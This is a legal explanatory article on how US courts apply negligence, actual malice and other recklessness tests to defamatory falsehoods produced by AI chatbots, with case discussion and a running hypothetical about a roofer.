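# Recklessness standards for false statements made by AI systems

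## What a court must decide when an AI system states a falsehood

Defamation law compensates people for false statements that damage their reputation. Since 2023, plaintiffs in the United States have brought defamation claims over chatbot answers and search summaries produced by large language models (AI systems that generate text). Fault is the hardest part of defamation law to apply to such text. American law generally makes a speaker pay only if the speaker was to blame for the falsehood, and a well-known plaintiff must show at least recklessness, which means roughly that the speaker knew the statement might well be false and made it anyway. Courts look for that awareness in the people behind the program, not in the program itself, and those people usually never saw the statement before a user did.

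### The elements of defamation

Suppose a homeowner asks the chatbot on a contractor-referral website whether a roofer named Alan Pruitt is reliable. The chatbot falsely replies that a court convicted Pruitt of insurance fraud in 2019. The homeowner hires someone else, and Pruitt hears why and sues.

Pruitt has to establish a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to a third party, fault, and damages. This list comes from *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), a Bloomberg Government article by two practicing lawyers. "Publication" means only that someone other than the plaintiff received the statement, so one homeowner is enough. States divide the elements differently. Delaware, for example, treats the requirement that the statement refer to the plaintiff as a separate element.

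Apart from fault, Pruitt's case is easy, but real cases have been harder. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first US AI defamation case to produce a reasoned decision, it was unclear whether the output stated a fact at all. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator, sued after ChatGPT told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken this as fact. As the law professor Eric Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, had seen its warnings, and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

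An AI system can also make a false statement by attributing to one person something that is true of another. Haynes Boone, a law firm that surveyed the early cases, describes a suit by the technologist Jeffery Battle against Microsoft, whose Bing search engine had merged him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist.

Walters conceded that he had suffered no harm. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, claims that customers left after reading a false AI statement that the state's attorney general was suing it. Some states presume harm for certain kinds of accusation, a doctrine known as defamation per se. Delaware has this doctrine. Tennessee does not, but it accepts emotional distress as harm, even without financial loss.

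### Developers, deployers and Section 230

Pruitt also has to choose whom to sue. The *developer* is the company that trained the model and set its behavior. The *deployer* is the company or person that uses the model or passes on its output, which in Pruitt's case is the referral website. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT, as is Google when it runs Gemini. The Bloomberg Government article leaves open which of these companies a court should regard as the publisher. It says more firmly that an algorithm cannot form an intent, so courts may instead ask whether the company was reckless in designing, training or deploying the model, or in failing to correct it after a complaint.

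Either company might hope for immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for content that others supply. The common view is that the statute does not cover text that a model generates itself. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the statute, agrees, and Reason quotes him as saying that a provider is immune only if it had no part in creating the content. The lawyer Jess Miers argues the opposite in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, because the output depends entirely on what the user asks. The law firm Crowell & Moring finds in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) that lower courts have reached different conclusions about generative AI and that the main question is still undecided.

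### How a language model produces a fluent falsehood

A language model builds its answer piece by piece, at each step picking a likely continuation of the text so far based on patterns in its training text. Unless the developer or deployer has connected the model to a search engine or a database, it does not look Pruitt up. The training text may contain thousands of sentences about contractors and fraud convictions and none about this roofer, but the model can still write a false sentence about Pruitt that reads as smoothly as a true one.

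Such an output is usually called a *hallucination*, a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact, without support in its sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that hallucinations have ordinary statistical causes. It treats the problem as one of sorting statements into correct and incorrect. Where the training data give a model no way to tell the two apart, some of what it generates will be incorrect. The paper adds that the usual ways of training and grading models reward guessing over admitting ignorance, which is relevant to the incentives that each legal standard creates.

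The kind of hallucination can matter to a plaintiff who wants to show what a company could have caught. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws on earlier research that separates errors about the world from errors about material the model had in front of it. Pruitt's conviction is an error about the world. The complaint of James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is closer to an error about a source. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, stated "according to Wikipedia" that he was serving a life sentence, when the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. Such an error is easier to check because the output can be compared with the source. A model may also produce a falsehood it did not invent,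 by repeating a misconception that was common in its training text.

Discussions of what a developer could have done often involve *calibration*, the match between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a calibrated system gives 80% confidence to each of a thousand claims, about 800 are true and 200 are false. The system still makes mistakes, but users can judge from its stated confidence how often to expect them. The chatbot in Pruitt's case was poorly calibrated if it stated a shaky guess as confidently as it would state the boiling point of water.

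*Abstention* means that a system declines to answer or says that it does not know. A simple method is to have the system answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, say 90%. This works only as well as the confidence scores do, and a higher threshold also suppresses answers that would have been right. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that retraining a model to say it does not know can make it overly cautious. The paper instead leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate rule for when to answer, with statistical guarantees on how often the system answers and how often its answers are correct. In the paper's experiments, 75% of the answers given were right, which is better than when the system answered everything but still leaves one answer in four wrong. Where a product has such a threshold, someone at the company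 chose it, probably with some idea of how many false answers would get through, and a court can examine that choice for fault.

### The levels of fault

Lawyers rank fault by how much the defendant knew or should have known. The table applies each level to the same false answer about Pruitt.

| Level | What the plaintiff must show | Pruitt's case at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Harm from the statement, with no need for fault | The answer was false and cost Pruitt a job. |
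| Negligence | Less care than a reasonable company would have taken, whatever the defendant believed | Nobody suspected an error, but a careful company would have tested answers about people's criminal records. |
| Recklessness | Awareness that the statement may well be false or, under some laws, an unjustifiably high risk that it is | The product team seriously doubted the answer about Pruitt and left it running. |
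| Willful blindness | Belief that a fact is highly probable, and deliberate avoidance of confirmation | A manager was all but sure that the conviction was invented and told staff not to check. |
| Knowledge | Actual knowledge that the statement is false | The manager had read the court records, knew that there was no conviction, and did nothing. |

The law treats willful blindness as knowledge, so the states of mind in the bottom two rows usually have the same consequences. The exact test for recklessness depends on the type of claim, so that standard is less settled than a single row can show.

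Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT to the public knowing that it would hallucinate. The court disagreed. It said that no case makes a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake," and that such a rule would expose a developer to liability for every error, no matter how much care it took. The rule would in effect impose strict liability, since every developer knows that its models sometimes state falsehoods. The court's reasoning seems right but limited. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done, so the court never had to say what reasonable care in building a chatbot consists of. A plaintiff who offered such evidence would be making a different argument.

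### Why the plaintiff's status matters

In the United States, how much fault a plaintiff has to prove depends on who the plaintiff is. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). In March 1960 the *Times* ran a full-page advertisement supporting the civil rights movement, which described police action against protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. The advertisement got some details wrong. For example, it said police had arrested Martin Luther King Jr. seven times, when they had arrested him four times. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, although the advertisement did not name him. The trial judge told the jury that the law presumed both falsity and malice, and the jury awarded Sullivan the full $500,000 he had asked for.

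This was close to strict liability for criticizing the government, and the Supreme Court reversed. It held that the First Amendment bars a public official from recovering damages for a falsehood about official conduct without proof of *actual malice*, meaning knowledge that the statement was false or reckless disregard of whether it was. The term has confused people ever since because ill will is neither required nor sufficient. A publisher who detests an official but honestly believes the story does not act with actual malice. Carelessness was not enough either. The Court found the evidence insufficient even though nobody at the *Times* had checked the advertisement, even against articles in the paper's own files that would have exposed the errors.

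In 1967 the Court extended the requirement to public figures, people who are prominent without holding office. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc* reports that in 1971 a plurality of the justices seemed ready to apply the same rule to private individuals whenever the subject was of public interest. The Court rejected that approach three years later, in a case brought by Elmer Gertz, a lawyer for the family of a young man whom a Chicago policeman had shot dead. A magazine had accused Gertz of taking part in a Communist campaign against the police. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) held, by five to four, that states may set their own standard for private plaintiffs, so long as they do not impose liability without fault.

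Private plaintiffs usually have to prove negligence. In Tennessee, for example, a plaintiff can succeed by showing that the defendant was negligent in failing to ascertain the truth. Pruitt, a roofer unknown outside his trade, would therefore have to show only that the company was careless. If he were a senator, he would have to prove that someone responsible for the chatbot's statement knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

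A *limited-purpose public figure* falls into a middle category, counting as public only in connection with a particular subject. The Georgia court found that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that he had chosen to join the public debate about gun rights and that his large radio audience gave him the means to answer a falsehood. The second reason fits chatbots a little less well. A radio host can rebut a newspaper story on the air, but when a false answer appears in private conversations, perhaps worded differently each time, the host has no obvious audience to correct.

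When the statement involves a matter of public concern, private plaintiffs must also prove actual malice to win punitive damages or damages that the law presumes without evidence of harm. This requirement could decide whether a case is worth bringing for someone like Pruitt, who may find it hard to show that one chatbot answer cost much money.

Actual malice also carries a higher standard of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that a fact is more likely true than not. Actual malice requires *clear and convincing evidence*, a standard well above that but below the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The *Sullivan* opinion requires "convincing clarity." A public figure therefore loses if the jury thinks it only slightly more likely than not that a company's engineers doubted an answer.

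### What a ruling means at each stage of a lawsuit

Courts have ruled on fault in AI cases at two stages, and readers who confuse them can easily misread the results. A *motion to dismiss* is a defendant's request to end the case before either side has gathered evidence. The judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the case survives, the parties go through discovery, in which each can demand documents and testimony from the other. *Summary judgment*, which comes after discovery, is a ruling without trial that a judge can grant only when the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters.

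A plaintiff may need little to survive a motion to dismiss in an AI defamation case. The most detailed ruling on such a motion is *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over statements by its AI tools, including that women had accused him of sexual assault. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, applying Delaware's rule that a claim need only be possible, a somewhat lower standard than the plausibility federal courts require. Google did not invoke Section 230. It argued that Starbuck had failed to properly allege publication, damages and actual malice.

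To plead publication, Starbuck relied on output from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the system a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on its output. The objection is fair and may well succeed later, but accepting it now would require the judge to draw an inference against the plaintiff, which the rules forbid on a motion to dismiss. Judge Adams also corrected Google's claim that Starbuck had to plead actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, because that burden applies to proof, after discovery. The decision therefore lets Starbuck look for evidence that someone at Google was reckless, but does not find that anyone was.

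In *Walters*, the Georgia court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss in January 2024, in a brief order that gave no reasons. In May 2025 it granted OpenAI summary judgment, holding that no jury could find actual malice. By then it had unrebutted expert testimony about OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations. Because that ruling rests on evidence, it carries more weight on fault than the one in *Starbuck*, but it is the decision of a single trial court on a thin record to which the plaintiff added little. Keene's suit against Google, in federal court in Illinois, has so far passed only the motion-to-dismiss stage. In September 2026 the judge let part of it proceed and treated even whether a disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact.

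## Choosing the recklessness test that governs the claim

Suppose a developer tests its model on questions about people with little online presence and finds that 40% of the answers are wrong. The developer releases the model anyway, and it tells a homeowner, without hedging, that a court convicted the roofer Alan Pruitt of insurance fraud. Whether the developer was reckless depends on the kind of lawsuit. Courts define recklessness differently for defamation and fraud, and in at least two ways for federal statutes. A known error rate of 40% satisfies some of these definitions much more easily than others.

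The claim determines which definition of recklessness applies, and the claim depends on what the falsehood did, so a plaintiff cannot pick the most convenient definition. Pruitt can sue for defamation because the answer hurt his reputation, but he could not sue for fraud because it never deceived him. The homeowner, who believed the answer and paid a more expensive roofer, might sue for fraud. Anyone judging the developer's conduct therefore has to identify the claim before weighing what the company knew.

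### Defamation: serious doubts about the truth

*Sullivan* made reckless disregard of the truth part of actual malice but barely defined it. The Supreme Court began to define it later in 1964, in a case about Jim Garrison, the district attorney of New Orleans. Garrison had quarreled with eight local judges over money for undercover vice investigations. At a press conference, he blamed them for a backlog of cases, called them lazy, and hinted at "racketeer influences." A Louisiana judge convicted him of criminal defamation, partly because Garrison could not reasonably have believed that all eight were guilty of what he alleged.

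The Supreme Court reversed in *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964). The trial judge had defined a reasonable belief as one for which an ordinarily prudent man could give a just and fair reason. Justice Brennan's opinion rejected that definition because failing it shows only negligence. Under the Constitution, a state may punish only false statements made with a "high degree of awareness of their probable falsity," and the same limit applies to civil suits.

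Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) turned that phrase into a test courts could apply. St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, read out a union member's answers in a televised speech. One answer from the member, J. D. Albin, falsely implied that Herman Thompson, a deputy sheriff, had taken money from a union boss. Thompson won $5,000. The Louisiana Supreme Court found St. Amant reckless because he had no personal knowledge about Thompson, relied on Albin's affidavit without evidence that Albin was truthful, did not check with the union office, did not consider whether the words were defamatory, and assumed he was not responsible for words he was only quoting.

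None of this was enough for the U.S. Supreme Court. The evidence must allow the conclusion that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the publication, regardless of what a reasonably prudent person would have published or investigated first. St. Amant's mistake about his legal responsibility did not show whether he doubted Albin. By the same reasoning, a deployer's mistaken belief that Section 230 protects it is not evidence that it doubted the chatbot's answer. St. Amant also had some grounds for trusting Albin, whom he had known for months. He had verified other parts of the story, and Albin had sworn to his answers and seemed to be putting himself in danger by giving them.

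A defendant cannot win just by testifying to a sincere belief, however. The Court gave examples of when a jury is unlikely to accept such testimony:

- The defendant made the story up.
- The story rests wholly on an unverified anonymous telephone call.
- The allegations are so improbable that only a reckless person would have circulated them.
- There are obvious reasons to doubt the informant or the accuracy of the informant's reports.

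A hallucination is closer to the unreliable informant's report than to the made-up story. People who invent a story know that they invented it, which is why invention is such good evidence of doubt, but nobody at the developer composed the sentence about Pruitt. The Court noted that Thompson had not shown any "unsatisfactory experience" on St. Amant's part with Albin. A company that has measured its model's errors on a particular kind of question has had that sort of experience with its source.

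The Court acknowledged the objection that the test rewards publishers for staying ignorant, and it conceded that fewer plaintiffs would recover than under a standard of reasonable care. But it reasoned that people would censor themselves about public officials if they had to meet that standard, so the First Amendment has to protect some false statements to protect true ones. Justice Fortas, dissenting, thought that St. Amant had a duty to check so serious an accusation and would have excused him only if he had made a good-faith effort to do so. The majority's position remains the law, although the Court's later *Harte-Hanks* decision distinguishes failure to investigate from purposeful avoidance of the truth.

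### Statutes: an obvious risk or a conscious one

Congress often uses words such as "willfully" or "knowingly" and leaves courts to decide whether they include recklessness. Two Supreme Court decisions show how much the answer depends on the statute.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives consumers damages of $100 to $1,000 when a company "willfully" violates it. In *Safeco Ins. Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a reckless violation counts as a willful one. The Act requires an insurer to notify customers when a credit report leads to an "increase" in what they pay. Safeco sent no notices to two new customers because it thought a first-time rate could not be an increase. The Court disagreed, so it had to decide whether the mistake was reckless.

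The Safeco opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, took its definition of recklessness from the common law. A company is reckless if it runs an unjustifiably high risk of harm and either knows of the risk or should know of it because it is so obvious. This test is objective, so a company can be reckless without ever having had a doubt. But the risk must be "substantially greater than the risk associated with a reading that was merely careless," as the law firm Simpson Thacher quotes the Court in a memo on the ruling. The Court found that Safeco was not reckless because the statute did not specify the starting point for measuring an increase, a trial judge had read it the same way as Safeco, and neither an appeals court nor the Federal Trade Commission had warned insurers against that reading.

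Defendants in other cases used this reasoning to argue that a company could not be reckless if its conduct fitted some reasonable reading of the law, whatever its managers actually believed. The Court rejected that argument for the False Claims Act, which covers people who "knowingly" submit false claims for government money. The Act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. A violator owes civil penalties and three times the government's damages (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

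The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023) concerned two pharmacy companies, SuperValu and Safeway, that had to bill government health programs at their "usual and customary" prices. According to the plaintiffs, both companies sold many drugs mostly at a discount but reported the higher list price. They had evidence that Safeway charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug but reported prices as high as $108. They also had internal emails in which SuperValu executives called the discounts a "stealthy approach." The lower court nevertheless ruled for the companies because someone else could reasonably have read "usual and customary" to mean the list price.

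A unanimous Supreme Court vacated the ruling. The test is what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, not what a reasonable person might have believed or what the company's lawyers thought of later. A defendant acts with reckless disregard if it is conscious of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" that its claim is false and submits it anyway. Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, compared the companies to a driver who passes a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds." The sign is vague, but if a police officer has already told the driver that anything over 50 mph is unreasonable, the driver can hardly defend going 80 by arguing that others might have read the sign differently.

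*SuperValu* did not overrule *Safeco*. The Court explained that *Safeco* had interpreted a different word in a different statute, and that even there it had considered only what a company knew or had reason to know. *SuperValu* establishes that consciously taking a risk is enough for recklessness under the False Claims Act, but the Court declined to decide whether missing an obvious risk is also enough.

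For a developer, the choice of test affects how much its staff's written records matter. Suppose engineers record serious worries about a model's answers, and an expert later testifies that a reasonable company could have trusted those answers. Under the defense the pharmacies wanted in *SuperValu*, the expert's testimony could have ended the case. Under the *SuperValu* ruling, the engineers' worries matter more, if the law attributes them to the company.

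### Fraud: more confidence than the speaker has

The fraud test goes back to a dispute over an English tramway company's prospectus, which told investors that the company had the right to run its trams by steam. The company needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, to do this and did not have it. An investor named Peek sued the directors for deceit, the English name for a fraud claim. The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for the statement.

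In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords reversed that decision. Lord Herschell wrote that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false." He regarded recklessness as a form of lacking belief, since people who do not care whether a statement is true have no real belief in it. An honest belief therefore defeats the claim, however carelessly the speaker formed it. The directors had thought the consent was a formality, because Parliament had already authorized steam after the company laid its plans before the Board. A general reporting to the Board had also written that the company had the authority.

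Herschell treated the grounds for a belief as evidence of whether the speaker really held it. A belief may be so baseless that a court concludes the speaker did not hold it. He added that a speaker who shuts his eyes to the facts is as fraudulent as a liar. He reached the result with some reluctance, since he thought there was much to be said for making company directors take reasonable care over a prospectus. But he thought Parliament should impose that duty, and he did not want judges to do so by stretching the meaning of fraud.

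American courts have widely adopted the *Derry* rule. Section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, restates it in terms that suit language models well. A false statement is fraudulent if its maker knows or believes that it is untrue, lacks the confidence in its accuracy that the maker states or implies, or knows that it lacks the basis the maker states or implies. The commentary, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *SuperValu*, adds that it is enough if a speaker is conscious of having neither knowledge of a matter nor belief in it, yet "chooses to assert it as a fact."

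Section 526's requirement about confidence matters most when a speaker is fairly sure but not certain. For example, an inspector might think there is a 60% chance that a roof is sound but tell the buyer, "The roof is sound." Under *Derry* alone, the inspector might argue that this was an honest belief because the roof was more likely sound than not. Under section 526, that argument fails if the buyer would have understood the sentence to express near-certainty, so the inspector should have said the roof was "probably" sound.

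Section 526 comes closer than the other recklessness tests to legally requiring calibration, but it compares the confidence a statement conveys, say 95%, with the speaker's actual confidence rather than the speaker's accuracy. The directors in *Derry* won because they sincerely believed what they said, even though they were overconfident.

The two comparisons give nearly the same result once a speaker has measured its own accuracy. A developer whose tests show that 60% of a certain kind of answer is right cannot honestly be 95% confident in one of those answers, unless it knows something more about that answer. The gap between the confidence it conveys and the confidence it holds is then close to the gap a calibration test would find. The developer can close this gap by making the model more accurate or by having it express doubt. Expressing doubt could also help under the other tests, but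 only the fraud rule treats the gap itself as the fault.

A fraud plaintiff has to prove more than the speaker's state of mind. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), Lord Justice Cotton required proof that the defendants intended people to act on the statement, and that the plaintiff acted on it and suffered a loss as a result. The defendants need not have wished to cheat anyone, because *Derry* makes motive immaterial. A director who sincerely hopes that investors will get rich can still commit fraud. American law generally also requires that the plaintiff's reliance was justifiable. These requirements exclude many victims of AI falsehoods. In *Walters*, for example, the journalist did not rely on ChatGPT's accusation, and Walters never believed it.

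### The 40% error rate under each test

The tests differ in whether they are subjective or objective and in how much risk they require. Some also let a defendant justify the risk.

| Test | Must the defendant have been aware of the problem? | How doubtful must the statement be? | Can a good reason for taking the risk help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual malice (*Garrison*, *St. Amant*) | Yes | Probably false, or doubtful enough to raise serious doubts | Not as part of the test |
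| Fair Credit Reporting Act (*Safeco*) | No, if the risk was obvious | Risk well above that of carelessness | Yes |
| False Claims Act (*SuperValu*) | Awareness is enough; the Court left open whether it is necessary | Substantial risk of falsity | Yes |
| Fraud (*Derry*, section 526) | Yes | No fixed level; less certain than the speaker implied | No, because motive is immaterial |

We can apply them to the developer from the opening example if we assume that the knowledge of the people who saw the 40% result counts as the company's. Whether it does is often a hard question. The accusation against Pruitt is false, and the model stated it without qualification.

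If Pruitt is a senator, he has to prove actual malice for the defamation claim. Taken literally, "probable falsity" means that a statement is more likely false than true, so an answer from a source that errs 40% of the time doesn't qualify. But a 40% error rate seems more than enough for "serious doubts," since few editors would print an accusation of crime from an informant who is wrong that often and then say they had no serious doubts. The Court in *St. Amant* treated the two phrases as the same test. Courts have had little reason to separate them, because human publishers rarely quantify their doubts.

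The 40% is also an average, and the error rate for accusations may be much higher. Suppose the developer tested 1,000 answers about obscure people, of which 50 accused someone of a crime. Few people have criminal convictions, so the model might have been wrong in 45 of those 50 answers and in 355 of the other 950. Those 400 errors make an overall rate of 40%, but the rate for accusations is 90%. A developer that knew this breakdown would know that an accusation like the one against Pruitt was probably false. That knowledge is much closer to what *Garrison* requires, so the developer would have a weaker defense than if it knew only the average.

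The defamation test tends to favor the developer because *St. Amant* requires doubts about the truth of the publication, and nobody at the company had considered the sentence about Pruitt. A court could hold that doubts about a whole class of answers extend to each answer in the class. *St. Amant* does not rule that out, but it does not settle the point, because the case involved one speaker and one story.

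The *Safeco* test points more toward liability. It would apply if, for instance, a company sold the model's answer to an insurer as a background report on Pruitt, and the report fell under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act requires credit reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports accurate. The company knew the risk, so a court need not ask what it should have known, only whether the risk was unjustifiably high. The Court gave no percentage, but selling reports about people when two in five are wrong looks far worse than carelessness, especially if the company could easily have made the model abstain. The company would do better to argue that the law was unclear, because nobody had told it whether the Act covers text that a model generates, much as nobody had told Safeco how to read "increase."

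*SuperValu* gives the clearest result on state of mind. Suppose a contractor uses the model to run background checks for a federal agency and certifies in its bills that the results are accurate. The contractor is conscious of a 40% chance that any given result is wrong, which is substantial in any ordinary sense, but bills the agency anyway. It cannot defend itself by arguing that another contractor might reasonably have trusted the model. The main uncertainty is what the contractor promised. If the contract was for unverified leads, a bill for unverified leads may not be false. The Act also covers only claims on government money, so it does not help Pruitt or the homeowner.

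The homeowner's fraud claim starts well because the developer had grounds for about 60% confidence in the answer, and a flat statement that a court convicted someone in 2019 normally conveys much more. It does not matter that the answer was more likely true than false. But section 526 concerns the confidence of the person who makes the statement, and the developer will say that it never made this one. The developer may also point to an on-screen notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, which could lower the confidence that a reasonable user would read into the answer. The homeowner must also show that the developer intended users to act on answers like this one, that relying on it was justifiable, and that the more expensive roofer was a real loss. Fraud law comes closest to describing what was wrong with the answer, but a chatbot user may still find a fraud claim hard to win.

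### The challenge to actual malice

The defamation test is the only one of these that sitting Supreme Court justices have openly proposed to abandon for public figures. Alan Dershowitz, an emeritus Harvard law professor who defended Donald Trump in the Senate's 2020 impeachment trial, made the latest attempt to end its use for them. According to the ABA Journal, he drew criticism for arguing that a president cannot be impeached for conduct motivated by a desire for reelection. He then sued CNN for $300 million. According to the National Constitution Center, he claimed that the network had falsely reported him as telling the Senate that bribery and extortion were not impeachable offenses.

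The case depended on *St. Amant*. CNN told the Supreme Court that every judge below had agreed there was no evidence that its commentators seriously doubted their account of the speech. It had also aired the full video and invited Dershowitz on air to explain himself. *CNN Says High Court Should Reject Dershowitz's Appeal* (Bolado, 2026) reported that CNN's brief called him a "uniquely unfit petitioner" for a constitutional showdown. The Court declined to hear the case on June 29, 2026, in what Whitehurst (2026), writing for the Associated Press, described as a brief, unexplained order.

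Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc* (Thomas, 2026). He wrote that the actual malice rule for public figures has no basis in the text, history or structure of the Constitution, and that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger defamation claims. In his view, the Court invented the rule in 1964 and should abandon it, whatever its practical merits.

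Defenders of the rule rely mostly on those practical merits. Masnick (2026) argues in *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* that it keeps powerful people from overwhelming their critics with expensive litigation. *Garrison* makes the related argument that, because federal officials have absolute immunity for defamatory statements within the scope of their duties, fairness requires some comparable protection for citizens who criticize officials. In 1964, some opponents thought the rule too weak. Justice Black doubted in *Garrison* that requiring malice would stop officials from punishing their critics, and Justice Douglas warned that juries would find malice too easily.

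The two sides are largely addressing different questions, since evidence that the rule protects critics does not answer a claim about what the Constitution originally meant. The practical defense also applies less well to AI systems than to newspapers. A chatbot does not withhold statements for fear of a lawsuit, but its developer might block answers about politicians, and users would then lose true information along with the false.

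Masnick reads the order as a sign that the other seven justices have no interest in the project. That may be right, but the Court gave no reasons, and a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits. Four justices must vote to hear a case, and only two publicly dissented. For now, public figures who sue over AI output must prove actual malice regardless of state law, as Adams noted in *Starbuck* less than a month later. If the Court abandoned the rule for public figures, state law would probably set the standard, as it does for private plaintiffs, and negligence could be enough. The tests for fraud and for the two federal statutes would not change.

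## Finding the person whose state of mind counts

The 40% example assumed that the company knew whatever its testers knew. In practice, different employees usually know different things. Suppose Pruitt is a senator and has to prove actual malice. An engineer at the developer has seen test results showing that the model's accusations of crime are usually false. A product manager who never saw those results approves the model's release. A support agent reads a complaint that the chatbot is inventing a fraud conviction for Pruitt, and closes the ticket without telling anyone. Together, the three know enough to make a publisher reckless. But only the manager decided that the chatbot would answer questions about crimes, and the manager had no doubts about its answers.

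### The model, an employee or the company

A court could look for recklessness in the model, in an individual employee, or in the company as a whole.

The model's own state of mind could count, even though nobody can sue the model and it has no money. Employers generally have to pay for false statements that employees make as part of their work, and a court could treat the model like an employee. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) rejects this idea because AI has no state of mind, and calls the search for one largely fruitless. If a court agreed and considered nobody else's state of mind, no public figure could win a case over a hallucination. If it instead treated some pattern inside the model as knowledge that the statement was false, the developer would have to pay for malice that no human had, which is close to strict liability.

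Courts have long dealt with defendants that have no minds of their own. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the corporation and the Hindu idol, have always acted through human officeholders. These people can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that role, so Rajagopalan thinks that making them legal persons would not solve the problem.

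Other scholars want to assign responsibility for an AI system's conduct without making the system a person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Courts could then attribute the conduct to developers, deployers, integrators or users, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) also offers a legal fiction for tracing culpability through AI systems.

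These proposals help less with actual malice than with other kinds of fault. A court can easily attribute Gemini's output to Google, but it also needs evidence that a person was aware that the statement was probably false, and a legal fiction cannot provide that evidence. Alabama's courts had presumed malice in *Sullivan*, and the U.S. Supreme Court said that a state cannot use presumptions to escape constitutional limits. A rule that treated a model's output as malicious would probably meet the same objection.

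Treating the company as a single mind would help Pruitt most. A court would combine what the engineer, the manager and the support agent knew, so the company could not protect itself by keeping them from sharing it. But the court could then find actual malice even if nobody at the company had a guilty mind. American defamation law rejects this approach.

### The bring-home requirement

The rule comes from *Sullivan*, where the Supreme Court held that articles left unchecked in the newspaper's own files did not establish that the *Times* "knew" the advertisement was false. The necessary state of mind had to be "brought home to the persons in the Times' organization having responsibility for the publication."

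Those people had relied on the good reputations of many of the listed sponsors and on a letter from A. Philip Randolph, whom they regarded as a responsible person, certifying that the sponsors had agreed to the use of their names. They also saw nothing in the text that broke the paper's rule against personal attacks. The Court thought this evidence showed negligence at most.

An AI company may hold information that could have alerted it to a false statement. A model's training text may include an accurate biography of the person its output defames. The company's logs may contain thousands of copies of the false answer, and a test report may sit unopened on a server. Under *Sullivan*, holding this information does not amount to knowledge unless the information reached someone responsible for the publication.

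The Delaware Supreme Court applied the rule to a modern media company in *Page v. Oath Inc.* (2022). Carter Page, an adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, sued Oath, which ran Yahoo News and HuffPost, over eleven articles about his alleged contacts with Russian officials. Michael Isikoff wrote the main article, and other employees and outside contributors wrote the remaining ten. Page admitted that he had not accused the other writers of actual malice. He argued that Isikoff and Oath had acted with actual malice and that the court could impute it to the others. His evidence against Oath included its former chief executive's support for Hillary Clinton.

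The court disagreed and required a plaintiff to show actual malice in the individuals responsible for publishing the statement before the company can be liable for what its employees did. Page also lost because the court found Isikoff's article at least substantially true. Justice Valihura dissented on that article and would have allowed the claim against Oath, but she too located the company's malice in a person, describing Oath as acting through Isikoff.

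The majority described the responsible people in one passage as those involved in drafting the statement, and in another as those involved in approving it. This makes little difference at a newspaper, because a reporter drafts the story and an editor approves it, but a chatbot may answer a question without anyone having drafted or approved the answer.

### When nobody reviews the sentence

If the rule covers only people who drafted or approved the exact words, a developer can never act with actual malice when its chatbot answers unsupervised. The developer would gain this immunity by removing human editors. That result seems hard to defend, and *Sullivan* does not require it. Nobody at the *Times* wrote the advertisement in that case, and the Court considered the state of mind of the employees who accepted it. Responsibility for a publication can therefore rest with people who control whether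 others' words appear.

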